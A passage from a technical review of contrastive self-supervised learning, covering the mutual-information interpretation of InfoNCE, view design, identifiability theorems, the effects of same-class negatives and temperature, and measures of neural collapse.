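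The claim that the loss maximises mutual information still appears in recent work. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025) includes the InfoNCE bound in its framework, and *Maximizing Incremental Information Entropy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) states as a lemma that minimising the loss is equivalent to maximising the information. The bound does not establish this equivalence, because it guarantees a minimum amount of shared information when the loss is low, but a high loss is compatible with any amount. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) shows that InfoNCE is not a consistent estimator of mutual information, so its estimate need not approach the true value as the data grow.

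### Equal information, different features

A more serious problem is that mutual information does not depend on how an embedding arranges its contents. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) calls it "reparameterization-invariant", so any reversible scrambling of the embedding leaves it unchanged. For example, the four images on a circle have mutual information $\log 4$ whether their order is cat, cat, dog, dog or the alternating one, in which no line can separate the cats from the dogs.

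Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, tested the implications of this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their two views were the top and bottom halves of each digit, and they evaluated the features of the top half with a linear probe. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half was about 85% accurate.

They first used encoders that are invertible whatever their weights, so the mutual information between the two embeddings was at its maximum before training and could not change. If mutual information determined the quality of the features, training should have made no difference, but it raised both the InfoNCE estimate and the probe's accuracy. The researchers then trained an encoder of the same design to make linear classification as hard as possible. A linear classifier did much worse on its output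 than on raw pixels, although the mutual information was still at its maximum. They compare this to saving an image as a PNG file, which loses no information but produces a string of bits that a linear classifier can do little with.

Another experiment varied the critic, the function that scores how well two embeddings match. The bound holds for any critic, and a more flexible one can bring it closer to the true mutual information. InfoNCE was near its maximum with all three critics tested, but a second bound differed between them. The simplest critic, which multiplies the embeddings through a single matrix, gave the loosest bound but the best features. The most flexible was a small neural network that took both embeddings together. It gave the tightest bound, but its features were barely better than pixels.

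A third test began with an encoder that copied its input almost exactly. The same random noise was added to both halves of each digit, so an encoder that maximised the mutual information between them would have kept it. Training instead made the encoder steadily harder to invert, while accuracy improved. This suggests that part of the benefit came from suppressing information that the views shared.

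These are small networks on an easy dataset, but the argument from invertible encoders doesn't depend on scale. Later evidence is consistent with it. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* introduces a corrected loss that estimates mutual information much more accurately but does not improve self-supervised features.

Tschannen and colleagues suggest viewing InfoNCE as metric learning, which trains an encoder to place each example closer to its positive than to its negatives. On this view, a simple critic helps because it forces the encoder to represent similarity as geometric closeness, which a linear probe can use. This view also fits the finding by van den Oord and colleagues that taking negatives from the same speaker produced better speech features. The mutual information account cannot justify that practice, because its bound requires independent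 negatives.

The inequality still holds when the negatives are independent, so the embeddings retain at least $\log N - \mathcal{L}$ nats of the information the views share. A loss below $\log N$ therefore rules out an encoder that maps every input to one point. The bound doesn't determine whether the retained information describes the object or the background, or whether a linear classifier could use it.

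### How much two views should share

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, also used information theory, but to choose the views. Their "InfoMin" principle is that the best views share everything the task needs and nothing else. If $x$ is the image, $y$ its label and $v_1, v_2$ the views, the best views minimise $I(v_1;v_2)$ while keeping $I(v_1;y)$ and $I(v_2;y)$ equal to $I(x;y)$. For example, sorting photographs into 1,000 equally common classes takes $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, about half of the 14.1 needed to identify each ImageNet photograph, and the rest is irrelevant to the task. Their proof that such views lead to the best features assumes that each encoder keeps all the information the views share and discards everything else, which a trained network may not do.

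With ideal views, instance discrimination would be impossible to solve. If a view of the beach photograph revealed only that it showed a dog, the network could not tell the photograph's other view from a view of any other dog. By the bound above, the loss with 65,537 candidates could not fall below 11.1 − 6.9 = 4.2. This may explain why, of the six encoders Chen and colleagues compared, the one best at matching views had the worst features.

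The principle predicts that accuracy should first rise and then fall as views share less. Tian and colleagues found this pattern in several settings, using the InfoNCE bound to estimate shared information:

- They cut two patches of 64 by 64 pixels from the same large photograph and moved them apart, from an offset of 64 pixels to one of 384. Linear-probe accuracy on two datasets peaked at 128.
- On ImageNet, accuracy peaked at a colour-distortion strength of 1.0. For cropping, it peaked when the smallest permitted crop covered 20% of the image.
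- They trained a small network to recolour images so that the colour channels, split into two views, shared as little as possible. Without labels, it usually removed too much. With 5,000 labels to protect the relevant information, it raised accuracy on ordinary RGB images from 81.5% to 86.0%. For a colour space that already separates brightness from colour, the gain was only from 86.6% to 87.0%.

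*On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) reports a similar curve, with the best transfer at an intermediate amount of shared information. Tian and colleagues also combined several stronger augmentations and reached 73.0% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, against SimCLR's 69.3%, but they changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of shared information.

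The curves are good evidence for an optimum strength of augmentation, but weaker evidence that the amount of shared information explains it, because the estimate of that amount depends on the network and has a ceiling. Tian and colleagues therefore changed only the views within each comparison. Another of their experiments shows that the amount of shared information is not enough to predict which features the encoder learns. They made videos of digits moving over photographs and controlled what the two views had in common. When the views shared only the digit, a linear probe misidentified it 16.8% of the time. When they shared the digit, its position and the background, the error was 88.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. The second pair of views shared just as much information about the digit, but the encoder relied on the background.

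The principle is therefore most useful as a warning that no set of views is best for every task. Engineers cannot use it to choose augmentations without some knowledge of the task, and they often train without labels because they do not yet know the tasks.

### Inverting the process that made the images

The second claim starts from a picture of how data arise. Suppose a few numbers, called latent factors, determine each image, as they do when a computer renders a scene from an object's position, rotation and colour. An encoder that recovered those numbers would be useful for almost any task. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that minimising InfoNCE produces such an encoder under the following premises:

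- The factors of an image form a point $z$ on the unit sphere, and images cover the sphere uniformly, so no combination of factors is more common than another.
- A generator $g$ turns each point into an image and never produces the same image from two different points.
- The factors $\tilde z$ of the positive follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the sphere's counterpart of a bell curve. Its density is proportional to $e^{\kappa\, z\cdot\tilde z}$, where a larger $\kappa$ means that positives stay closer to $z$. All factors vary to the same degree, and the positive has some chance of landing anywhere on the sphere.
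- The encoder $f$ maps images to a sphere with the same number of dimensions. It is smooth, and flexible enough to match the distribution of positives.
- Training reaches the lowest possible loss with an unlimited number of negatives.

The embedding of an image is then its vector of factors, rotated or reflected, and possibly rescaled. A linear probe can undo all of these changes, so it can recover every factor.

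The proof starts from Wang and Isola's large-sample limit and shows that the loss becomes a cross-entropy between two distributions of positives, the true one and the one implied by the embeddings. The implied distribution has density proportional to $e^{h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)/\tau}$, where $h(z)=f(g(z))$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match, so at the minimum $h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)/\tau = \kappa\, z\cdot\tilde z$ for every pair of points. Up to scale, the encoder therefore preserves every angle between factor vectors, and the only maps of a sphere that do this are rotations and reflections.

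The premise about positives makes the arrangement of different images matter. Suppose the true factors of the four images place them around a circle in the order cat, cat, dog, dog. With $\kappa = 2$, an image's positive comes from the same image with probability 0.78, from each of its two neighbours with probability 0.10, and from the opposite image with probability 0.01. At a temperature of 0.5, the cross-entropy is 0.73 for embeddings in the true order and 0.91 for embeddings in the alternating order. The two orders tied before because each image's positives came only from that image. Here positives sometimes come from a neighbour, and the alternating order has a higher cross-entropy because it puts one of each image's two true neighbours on the opposite side of the circle.

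In simulations with ten factors, Zimmermann and colleagues measured recovery by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true factors that a linear function of the embedding reproduces. $R^2$ was 99.4% when all the premises held and stayed above 98% when they changed the shape of the distributions. It fell sharply only when images were more tightly clustered than positive pairs, so that positives no longer stood out from negatives.

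They then rendered 250,000 images of a teapot from ten known factors. When the positives and the loss matched a version of the theorem for factors in a box rather than on a sphere, $R^2$ was 96.7%. The usual spherical embedding reduced it to 65.7%, and replacing the matched positives with SimCLR's augmentations reduced it further, to 45.5%. The theorem is therefore robust to some violations of its assumptions, but not to those in ordinary contrastive training.

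### Content and style

A von Mises–Fisher distribution gives every point on the sphere some chance of being the positive. If one of the latent factors is the kind of object in the image, the augmentation must occasionally change a dog into a different kind of object, which real augmentations are designed never to do.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, replaced this premise with a more realistic one. They divided the factors into content, which is identical in both views, and style, which may change. For the beach photograph, the breed of the dog would be content, while its position in the frame and the exact colours would be style. Content may influence style, as when a species of hare tends to match its surroundings.

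Their main theorem concerns an encoder that minimises the alignment loss minus the entropy of its embeddings, an objective that InfoNCE approximates when there are many negatives. If every style factor has some chance of changing and the generator is smooth and invertible, the embedding is an invertible function of the content alone. Alignment removes style because style differs between views, and entropy is highest when the embedding keeps all the content. The theorem also requires the encoder to have exactly as many outputs as there are content factors. In simulations, encoders with too few outputs lost some content, and those with too many encoded style in the extra outputs.

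This guarantee is weaker than the one by Zimmermann and colleagues, because an invertible function can scramble the content so that no linear probe can recover it. It also defines content by the augmentations. Anything they never change is content, including a watermark, and anything they change is style, even if it is needed for a later task.

To test the theory on images, von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered objects of seven classes with ten other known factors. When they made views by changing the rendering factors themselves, a linear probe always identified the class. With image augmentations, the result depended on the combination:

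| Augmentation | Class accuracy | $R^2$ for background colour |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 42% | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 14% | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% | 0.02 |

These augmentations are not meant to change the class, so the theorem predicts that the embedding will preserve it under all of them. With small crops alone, accuracy was no better than guessing among seven classes. The embedding instead recorded the background colour, which could identify an image just as the orange sand could identify the beach. Von Kügelgen and colleagues offer several reasons for the failure. A crop or colour change can produce images that the renderer could not, which introduces new factors that may stay constant across views and be recorded instead of class. Augmentations also tend to change several factors together, whereas the theorem needs the factors to vary more freely.

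### What ordinary augmentations do to the factors

The division into content and style is an idealisation. Blurring an image changes its sharpness moderately, while cropping it to a small patch changes its layout drastically. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, modelled this by letting each factor change by a different amount. In their simulations, the standard loss recovered the more stable factors and almost nothing of the more variable ones. They then added a trainable weight for each embedding dimension to account for these differences, and proved that the new loss, AnInfoNCE, recovers all the factors.

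The true factors of photographs are unknown, so the researchers tested whether a linear probe could predict which augmentations had been applied to an image. If the encoder discards style, the probe should do little better than guessing, which is right 50% of the time.

| Dataset and loss | Identifying augmentations | Identifying classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, InfoNCE | 57.7% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE | 80.5% | 88.4% |
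| ImageNet, InfoNCE | 74.4% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet, AnInfoNCE | 79.3% | 59.0% |

AnInfoNCE retained more information but gave worse features for classification. This counts against the view that contrastive features are useful because they recover the factors behind the data, but doesn't fully refute it, because the loss was correcting for the wrong distribution. When Rusak and colleagues made views of rendered objects by changing the true factors, AnInfoNCE recovered more of them with no loss of class accuracy. The trade-off appeared when they combined several ordinary augmentations. On MNIST, they found that the factors of augmented images did not follow the bell curve the theory assumes and could form two separate clusters.

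Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, showed that if some factors never change between an image and its positives, an encoder that recovers all the factors faithfully no longer has the lowest loss. Such factors violate what they call the diversity condition, which requires that the positives of any image be able to reach every region of factor space that the data occupy.

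The proof constructs an encoder with a lower loss than the faithful one. It writes the factors as $(u,v)$, where $u$ stays fixed and $v$ varies between views, then multiplies $v$ by a number slightly below 1 and rescales the vector to length 1. Positives differ only in $v$, so they move closer together, and alignment improves in proportion to the amount of shrinking. The embeddings also become less uniform, but for small changes this raises the loss only in proportion to the square of the shrinking. A small enough distortion therefore always lowers the loss. Larger networks and more data do not help, because the faithful encoder no longer minimises the loss.

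In simulations on a sphere with three coordinates, fixing one coordinate reduced $R^2$ from about 1.00 to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the five generators, and to 0.72 for the fifth. Zaliaduonis and colleagues also tried a corrected loss whose negatives share the fixed factor with the original image. Faithful recovery minimises this loss, but so do other solutions, and $R^2$ rose only to between 0.60 and 0.65 in the four worst cases. Encoders designed to invert the particular generator reached 0.88 or above wherever they were available.

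Their result is compatible with the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, which guarantees only that the embedding preserves the fixed factors in some form. A low linear $R^2$ can mean that the embedding encodes those factors nonlinearly, not that it has lost them. The accuracy of a linear probe or a nearest-centroid classifier, however, depends on how the factors are encoded.

The recovery claim is strongest when positives come from natural variation in the factors. Zimmermann and colleagues tested it on the outlines of pedestrians in street videos, with nearby frames as positive pairs. When the loss matched how the factors change between frames, which is mostly by small amounts with occasional large jumps, the average correlation between recovered and true factors was between 0.74 and 0.81, compared with 0.58 to 0.68 for a poorly matched loss. For photographs with ordinary augmentations,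 the evidence supports a weaker claim, that the encoder tends to discard what the augmentations change most, and that what it keeps of the rest depends on which augmentations are combined. The theorems do not guarantee that the encoder keeps the object's class or places images of the same class close together.

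## Whether images of the same class are pushed apart

Instance discrimination treats photographs of two different dogs as negatives, so minimising the loss pushes them apart, although a useful encoder would bring them together. This is the most common objection to the method. The strength of the push depends on the temperature and the number of classes. When researchers used labels to remove same-class negatives from image training, linear-probe accuracy rose by 1 to 12 percentage points, so these negatives do some harm. Encoders trained with them still largely group images by class, and the loss alone does not explain why.

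### Collisions between latent classes

Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, assume that every image belongs to a hidden, or latent, class. In their model, a positive pair is two independent draws from one class. A negative is drawn from the whole dataset, so with some probability $q$ it comes from the same class as the positive pair. They call this a class collision. For ten equally common classes, $q$ is 0.1.

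With one negative, the contrastive loss in their model is

$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x)\cdot f(x^+) - f(x)\cdot f(x^-)\big)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is a convex function that falls as the positive's lead over the negative grows, scaled so that $\ell(0)=1$. If we replace $f(x^+)$ and $f(x^-)$ by the mean embeddings of their classes, the loss can only fall, because the average of a convex function is never below the function of the average. In a collision the two means are identical, the lead is zero and the loss is 1. Otherwise, what remains is the loss $L_{\text{mean}}$ of a classifier that compares an embedding with two class means. Hence $L \ge q + (1-q)L_{\text{mean}}$, or

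$$L_{\text{mean}}(f) \le \frac{L(f)-q}{1-q}.$$

With ten classes and a contrastive loss of 0.4, the classifier's average loss on pairs of classes is at most 0.33.

This guarantee is useful only if some encoder has a low contrastive loss, and collisions may prevent that. When all three images come from one class, nothing distinguishes the positive from the negative, so the loss averages at least 1 for any encoder. It equals 1 if the encoder maps the whole class to a single point, and can be much higher if the class is spread out. Arora and colleagues constructed an example with two classes of two points each. One encoder separates the classes perfectly but spreads each class along an irrelevant direction. With enough spread, its contrastive loss exceeds that of a useless encoder that maps every input to zero, so minimising the loss would favour the useless encoder.

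In this model, collisions penalise spread within a class, so they don't push images of dogs apart. In ordinary practice, such as SimCLR, the positive is instead another view of the same photograph, so moving the other images of dogs away makes the positive easier to identify.

With $K$ negatives and $C$ equally common classes, the model's penalty on spread has a weight of roughly $K/C$ when $K$ is much smaller than $C$. Arora and colleagues concluded that negatives beyond some threshold could hurt. They tested this on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and on sentences from 3,029 Wikipedia articles, using labels to draw each positive from the same class or article. Extra negatives stopped helping after a point in these tests, but later experience contradicted the prediction that they could hurt.

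However, the survey *Empirical Evaluation and Theoretical Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) notes that developers of later contrastive methods got better results with large numbers of negatives. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet with batches of 256 to 2,048 photographs. Linear-probe accuracy was 4.2 points lower with the smallest batch than with the largest. The prediction that more negatives would hurt results had a weak basis anyway, because an upper bound on the error can rise while the error itself falls. The assumption about positives also fails for two views of one photograph.

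### The push on each negative

The gradient of InfoNCE shows how strongly the loss acts on each similarity. Write $p_+$ for the probability that the loss assigns to the positive and $p_i$ for the probability of negative $i$. As before, the loss is $-s_+/\tau$ plus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i} = \frac{p_i}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_+} = -\frac{1-p_+}{\tau}.$$

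Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers every negative's similarity and raises the positive's. The pull on the positive equals the sum of the pushes on the negatives. Negative $i$ receives a share of the push equal to

$$r_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

For the photograph of the dog on the beach, the shares are as follows.

| Negative | Similarity | Share at $\tau=0.5$ | Share at $\tau=0.1$ |
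|---|---|---|---|
| Other dog | 0.5 | 59% | 98% |
| Sailing boat | 0.1 | 26% | 2% |
| Teapot | −0.2 | 15% | 0.1% |

In this case, the push on the other dog is weaker despite its larger share. At the lower temperature, the positive already has a probability of 0.98, so the gradient on the other dog falls from 0.51 to 0.18. If the other dog's similarity were 0.85, nearly as high as the positive's 0.9, lowering the temperature would raise its gradient from 0.82 to 3.8. A low temperature therefore pushes hardest on images whose similarity is close to the positive's, and these are often of the same class.

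The share of the push that falls on same-class negatives also depends on the number of classes. Suppose two images have similarity 0.5 if they belong to the same class and 0 otherwise. With ten equally common classes, same-class negatives receive 23% of the push at a temperature of 0.5 and 94% at 0.1. With 1,000 equally common classes, they receive 0.3% and 13%.

The gradient may also explain why more negatives helped. Its size is proportional to $1-p_+$, which is close to zero when there are few negatives and the positive is easy to find. At a temperature of 0.1, this factor is 0.018 for the beach photograph. Huang and colleagues divided the loss by this factor and also adjusted the temperature during training. Reducing the batch from 2,048 to 256 then lowered performance by 2.6 points instead of 4.2, so part of the advantage of many negatives probably comes from stronger gradients. Removing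 the positive from the denominator of InfoNCE, which gives the decoupled contrastive loss, has a similar effect.

### Uniformity and tolerance

Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, argued that the temperature creates a dilemma. A low temperature separates close neighbours and spreads the embeddings evenly, but breaks up groups of similar images. A high temperature tolerates such groups but leaves the embeddings crowded. To measure "tolerance", they took the average cosine similarity between images of the same class. Their results on a 100-class subset of ImageNet show both trends (lower values of the uniformity metric mean a more even spread):

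| Temperature | Uniformity metric | Same-class similarity | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | −3.92 | 0.09 | 71.5% |
| 0.3 | −3.69 | 0.38 | 75.1% |
| 0.7 | −3.32 | 0.43 | 69.0% |
| 1.0 | −3.08 | 0.46 | 63.6% |

Accuracy also peaked at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.3 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. As the temperature approaches zero, only the negative most similar to the image affects the loss, and only if it is more similar than the positive. Networks trained on that limiting loss learned nothing useful. As the temperature grows without limit, the loss pushes all negatives away equally, and training with this limiting loss reduced accuracy on the ImageNet subset to 48.1%.

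These measurements show that an intermediate temperature works best, but they do not show that separating images of the same class causes the worse results at low temperatures. High same-class similarity is not enough by itself, because an encoder that maps every image to the same point maximises it. Images of the same class must also be closer to each other than to images of other classes.

Another experiment by Wang and Liu does not fit the dilemma well. They pushed every negative away equally, as in the high-temperature limit, but used only the 4,095 nearest images as negatives. On CIFAR-10, same-class similarity was just 0.03, compared with 0.18 for ordinary training at a temperature of 0.3, yet accuracy was higher (84.8% against 83.3%). CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so many of those 4,095 neighbours were probably from the same class. Pushing them away did not prevent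 the encoder from learning features that separate the classes. On the ImageNet subset, the same method reached 74.3%, slightly below the best ordinary result.

### Debiased losses and adaptive temperature

One remedy estimates how much same-class images contribute to the loss and subtracts it. Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, first confirmed in a synthetic setting that choosing negatives with truly different labels improves performance. They then developed a correction that needs no labels. If a fraction $\rho$ of the data belongs to the image's own class, the distribution of all data is a mixture of same-class and different-class images. Rearranging the mixture gives the distribution of true negatives:

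$$p_{\text{different}} = \frac{p_{\text{data}} - \rho\,p_{\text{same}}}{1-\rho}.$$

The average exponential over true negatives therefore equals the average over all negatives minus $\rho$ times the average over same-class images, all divided by $1-\rho$. Without labels, views of the image itself can stand in for other members of its class. At a temperature of 0.5, the average exponential over the three negatives in the example is 1.54, and the exponential for the positive is 6.05. With $\rho = 0.1$, the corrected average is $(1.54-0.1\times6.05)/0.9$, or 1.04. The true average for the boat and the teapot is 0.95, so the correction works well here.

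The estimate can also be badly wrong, because another view of the same dog is usually much more similar to the original view than a different dog is. With $\rho=1/3$, the actual share of dogs among the three negatives, the corrected average would be negative. An average of exponentials cannot be negative, so the estimate needs a lower limit. The method also requires a value for $\rho$. As *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) explains, Chuang and colleagues treat $\rho$ as a constant, although a common class needs a larger correction than a rare one. Even so, Chuang and colleagues report consistent improvements on benchmarks in vision, language and reinforcement learning.

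Huang and colleagues instead change the temperature as training proceeds. Early on, an image's nearest negatives may have little in common with it, so a strong push is harmless. Later, they are more likely to show the same kind of object. The method uses the average similarity $A$ of positive pairs in the batch as a sign of progress and sets

$$\tau = \tau_0\,\big[1+\alpha(A-A_0)\big],$$

where $\tau_0$, $\alpha$ and $A_0$ are constants. With $\tau_0=0.1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $A_0=0$, the temperature rises from 0.11 when positives have an average similarity of 0.2 to 0.145 when it reaches 0.9.

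On ImageNet with batches of 512, the adaptive temperature alone raised SimCLR's accuracy from 64.0% to 64.9%. Correcting the size of the gradient alone raised it to 65.0%, and both changes together raised it to 65.2%. With a higher learning rate, the gradient correction raised accuracy from 65.6% to 67.8%, and the adaptive temperature added only 0.3 points more. On a 100-class subset, the adaptive temperature added about one point. These gains are consistent with some harm from same-class negatives, but they do not measure that harm because changing the temperature affects all negatives.

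### Removing same-class negatives

*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Yang and Galanti, 2025) replied to the objection by comparing the ordinary loss with one that leaves out same-class negatives. The second loss uses labels only to decide which negatives to leave out, and never pulls images of two different dogs together. Both losses are decoupled, which means the denominator doesn't include the positive.

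For a given view, let $Z_{\text{same}}$ be the sum of exponentials over other images of its class and $Z_{\text{diff}}$ the sum over images of different classes. The positive contributes equally to the two losses, so their difference is

$$\log(Z_{\text{same}}+Z_{\text{diff}})-\log Z_{\text{diff}} = \log\Big(1+\frac{Z_{\text{same}}}{Z_{\text{diff}}}\Big).$$

This is never negative. Luthra and colleagues use cosine similarities without dividing by a temperature, which is the same as a temperature of 1, so each exponential lies between $e^{-1}$ and $e$. In the worst case, every same-class term is $e$ and every other term is $e^{-1}$, a ratio of $e^2$. With $C$ classes of equal size, there is one same-class image for every $C-1$ others, which gives

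$$0 \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{no same-class}} \le \log\Big(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\Big).$$

The limit is 0.60 for ten classes, 0.072 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000. It holds for any encoder and any data, so it does not depend on the assumption about positives that restricted the analysis by Arora and colleagues.

Temperature weakens this guarantee considerably. Dividing the similarities by $\tau$ changes $e^2$ to $e^{2/\tau}$, with the following results:

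| Classes | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=0.5$ | $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.96 | 17.8 |
| 100 | 0.072 | 0.44 | 15.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.053 | 13.1 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the bound guarantees almost nothing, even with 1,000 classes. For comparison, random guessing among MoCo's 65,537 candidates gives a loss of 11.1. The true difference is usually much smaller than the bound. With 1,000 classes at this temperature, the difference is 0.14 if same-class images have similarity 0.5 and the rest have similarity 0.

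To test the theorem, Luthra and colleagues trained SimCLR-style networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. The difference between the losses grew slightly during training but always stayed below the bound, and it shrank as they added classes. They also trained networks directly on the loss without same-class negatives. Both kinds of network reached similar values of that loss, but their features differed in quality. The next table gives accuracy with 100 labelled images per class.

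| Dataset and test | Ordinary loss | Same-class negatives removed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, linear probe | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10, nearest centroid | 85.3% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100, linear probe | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100, nearest centroid | 57.3% | 70.8% |
| mini-ImageNet, linear probe | 72.9% | 81.3% |
| mini-ImageNet, nearest centroid | 69.0% | 79.8% |

The improvement in percentage points was larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the bound on the difference in loss is about eight times smaller. As a share of the errors, the improvement did shrink. Removing same-class negatives eliminated 68% of linear-probe errors on CIFAR-10 and 31% on each of the other two datasets. A tiny difference in loss can thus accompany a large difference in accuracy. (The same paper also bounds the error of classifiers trained on a few labels, using the spread of each class.)

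Same-class negatives did less harm in speaker recognition, where each class is one person's voice. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) describes training with 5,994 speakers and 32,768 negatives per example. The chance that at least one negative comes from the same speaker as the example is $1-(1-1/5994)^{32768}$, or 99.6%, but on average only 0.017% of the negatives do. Using labels to discard these negatives reduced the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common) by a relative 6.7%, to 7.92%.

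### Random labels satisfy the same bound

The theorem cannot by itself explain why meaningful classes emerge, because it holds for every balanced labelling. Suppose we divide ImageNet's photographs at random into 1,000 equal groups, each mixing dogs, boats and teapots. At a temperature of 1, the contrastive loss is also within 0.007 of a loss that ignores negatives from the same random group. Luthra and colleagues note that the bound doesn't depend on the labelling. It therefore doesn't distinguish the real classes from the random groups, so something else must make the encoder group dogs with dogs.

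Nearly equal losses can also have very different minimisers. Luthra and colleagues proved that, if the embedding has at least $C-1$ dimensions and the encoder can be any function, every minimiser of the loss without same-class negatives sends each class to a single point. The proof also applies to the random groups, so an encoder that minimises the loss without same-group negatives merges the 1,280 unrelated photographs in each group into one point. Its ordinary contrastive loss is at most 0.007 above that minimum. No encoder can have an ordinary loss below the minimum, because the ordinary loss is always at least as large as the loss without same-group negatives. The encoder that merges unrelated photographs is therefore within 0.007 of the best possible contrastive loss. The bound is looser at lower temperatures, so the argument is weaker there.

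A bound on classification performance therefore needs a quantity that depends on the real classes. *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds one to the contrastive loss. This "internal discrepancy" is the average distance between the mean embedding of an image's positives and the mean embedding of its class. It is zero in the model by Arora and colleagues, because an image's positives are drawn from its whole class. In the example of four images on a circle, where each image's views share one point, it is 0.71 for the order cat, cat, dog, dog and 1 for the alternating order, although both orders have the same contrastive loss. The discrepancy precisely describes what the contrastive loss leaves out, but calculating it requires the labels, and the bound doesn't explain why training without labels should make it small.

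### Comparing the two kinds of training

Similar losses might still lead to similar encoders. Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, tested this by training pairs of networks from the same starting weights, with the same batches and augmentations. One network in each pair was trained with the ordinary loss and the other with a loss that excluded same-class negatives. They then calculated the similarities between all pairs of images in each network and compared the two sets using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when the patterns match.

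After 1,000 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the CKA between the first two networks was 0.87. The CKA with a network that also pulled images of the same class together was only 0.043. Removing same-class negatives therefore changes the geometry much less than adding same-class positives. The weights of the first two networks still moved steadily apart, because very different weights can produce similar embeddings.

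The agreement was weaker with fewer classes and at lower temperatures, consistent with the gradient calculation. It also declined with much longer training. Accuracy differed less than in the earlier experiments. On Tiny-ImageNet, removing same-class negatives raised linear-probe accuracy from 44.6% to 45.8%. The gain was 2.7 points on CIFAR-100, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 7.3 on mini-ImageNet, so the number of classes does not reliably predict the size of the gain.

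Luthra and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the agreement, but it guarantees much less agreement than they measured. It contains the factor $e^{2/\tau}$ and another that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over training. They acknowledge that the bound can become vacuous after the first few epochs of large-scale training. More classes tighten it only to a limited extent, because it also includes an allowance for chance variation in the make-up of each batch. For a batch of 512 and 99% confidence, this allowance is at least 0.10, while the corresponding term for 1,000 classes is 0.001.

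Like the theorem about losses, this bound holds for random groups of images as well as real classes. A useful control would therefore be a network trained to ignore negatives from the same random group. If its representations were just as similar to those from ordinary contrastive training, the CKA of 0.87 would show that leaving out a few negatives changes little, but it would not be evidence that the ordinary loss contains hidden information about classes.

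## Compactness within a class

The contrastive loss does not determine how tightly the images of a class cluster, so researchers use labels to measure the clustering after training. Networks trained on labels gather their training images into a small, dense group for each class. Self-supervised networks mostly don't, yet simple classifiers work well on their features because these classifiers don't need such tight groups. A classifier can separate dogs from cats even when the embeddings of dogs differ greatly from one another, provided they differ little along the direction from dogs to cats.

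### Neural collapse

Write $\mu_i$ for the mean embedding of class $i$. The within-class spread $v_i$ is the average squared distance between the embeddings of that class and $\mu_i$. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to this spread when a classifier keeps training after it has stopped making mistakes on its training images. They trained 480 networks of three designs on seven image datasets and observed four changes, which they named neural collapse:

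- The spread within each class shrinks towards zero.
- The class means become equally far from their common centre and as far apart from one another as possible. With three classes, they form an equilateral triangle.
- The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with the mean of that class.
- The classifier comes to make the same decisions as a nearest-centroid classifier.

These changes concern training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes settings where greater collapse on the training set coincided with worse results on new images and in transfer.

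Contrastive training does not tell the encoder which examples share a class. If the loss leaves out same-class negatives, the ideal solution is full collapse, where every example of a class maps to the same point. But Luthra and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that we cannot expect this of the ordinary loss, because the features would then contain only the class. An encoder also cannot collapse fully for two different labellings at once. If all dogs map to one point, the features contain no information about whether a dog is indoors or outdoors.

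### Total and directional spread

Spread matters only in relation to the distance between classes. The class-distance-normalised variance (CDNV) of classes $i$ and $j$ is therefore

$$V_{ij} = \frac{v_i+v_j}{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}.$$

It is zero under complete neural collapse and does not change if we rescale all the embeddings.

The directional CDNV counts only the spread along the line between the two means. Let $u_{ij}$ be the vector of length 1 that points from $\mu_i$ to $\mu_j$. Then

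$$\tilde V_{ij} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(u_{ij}\cdot f(x)\big)}{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2},$$

where $x$ is a random image of class $i$.

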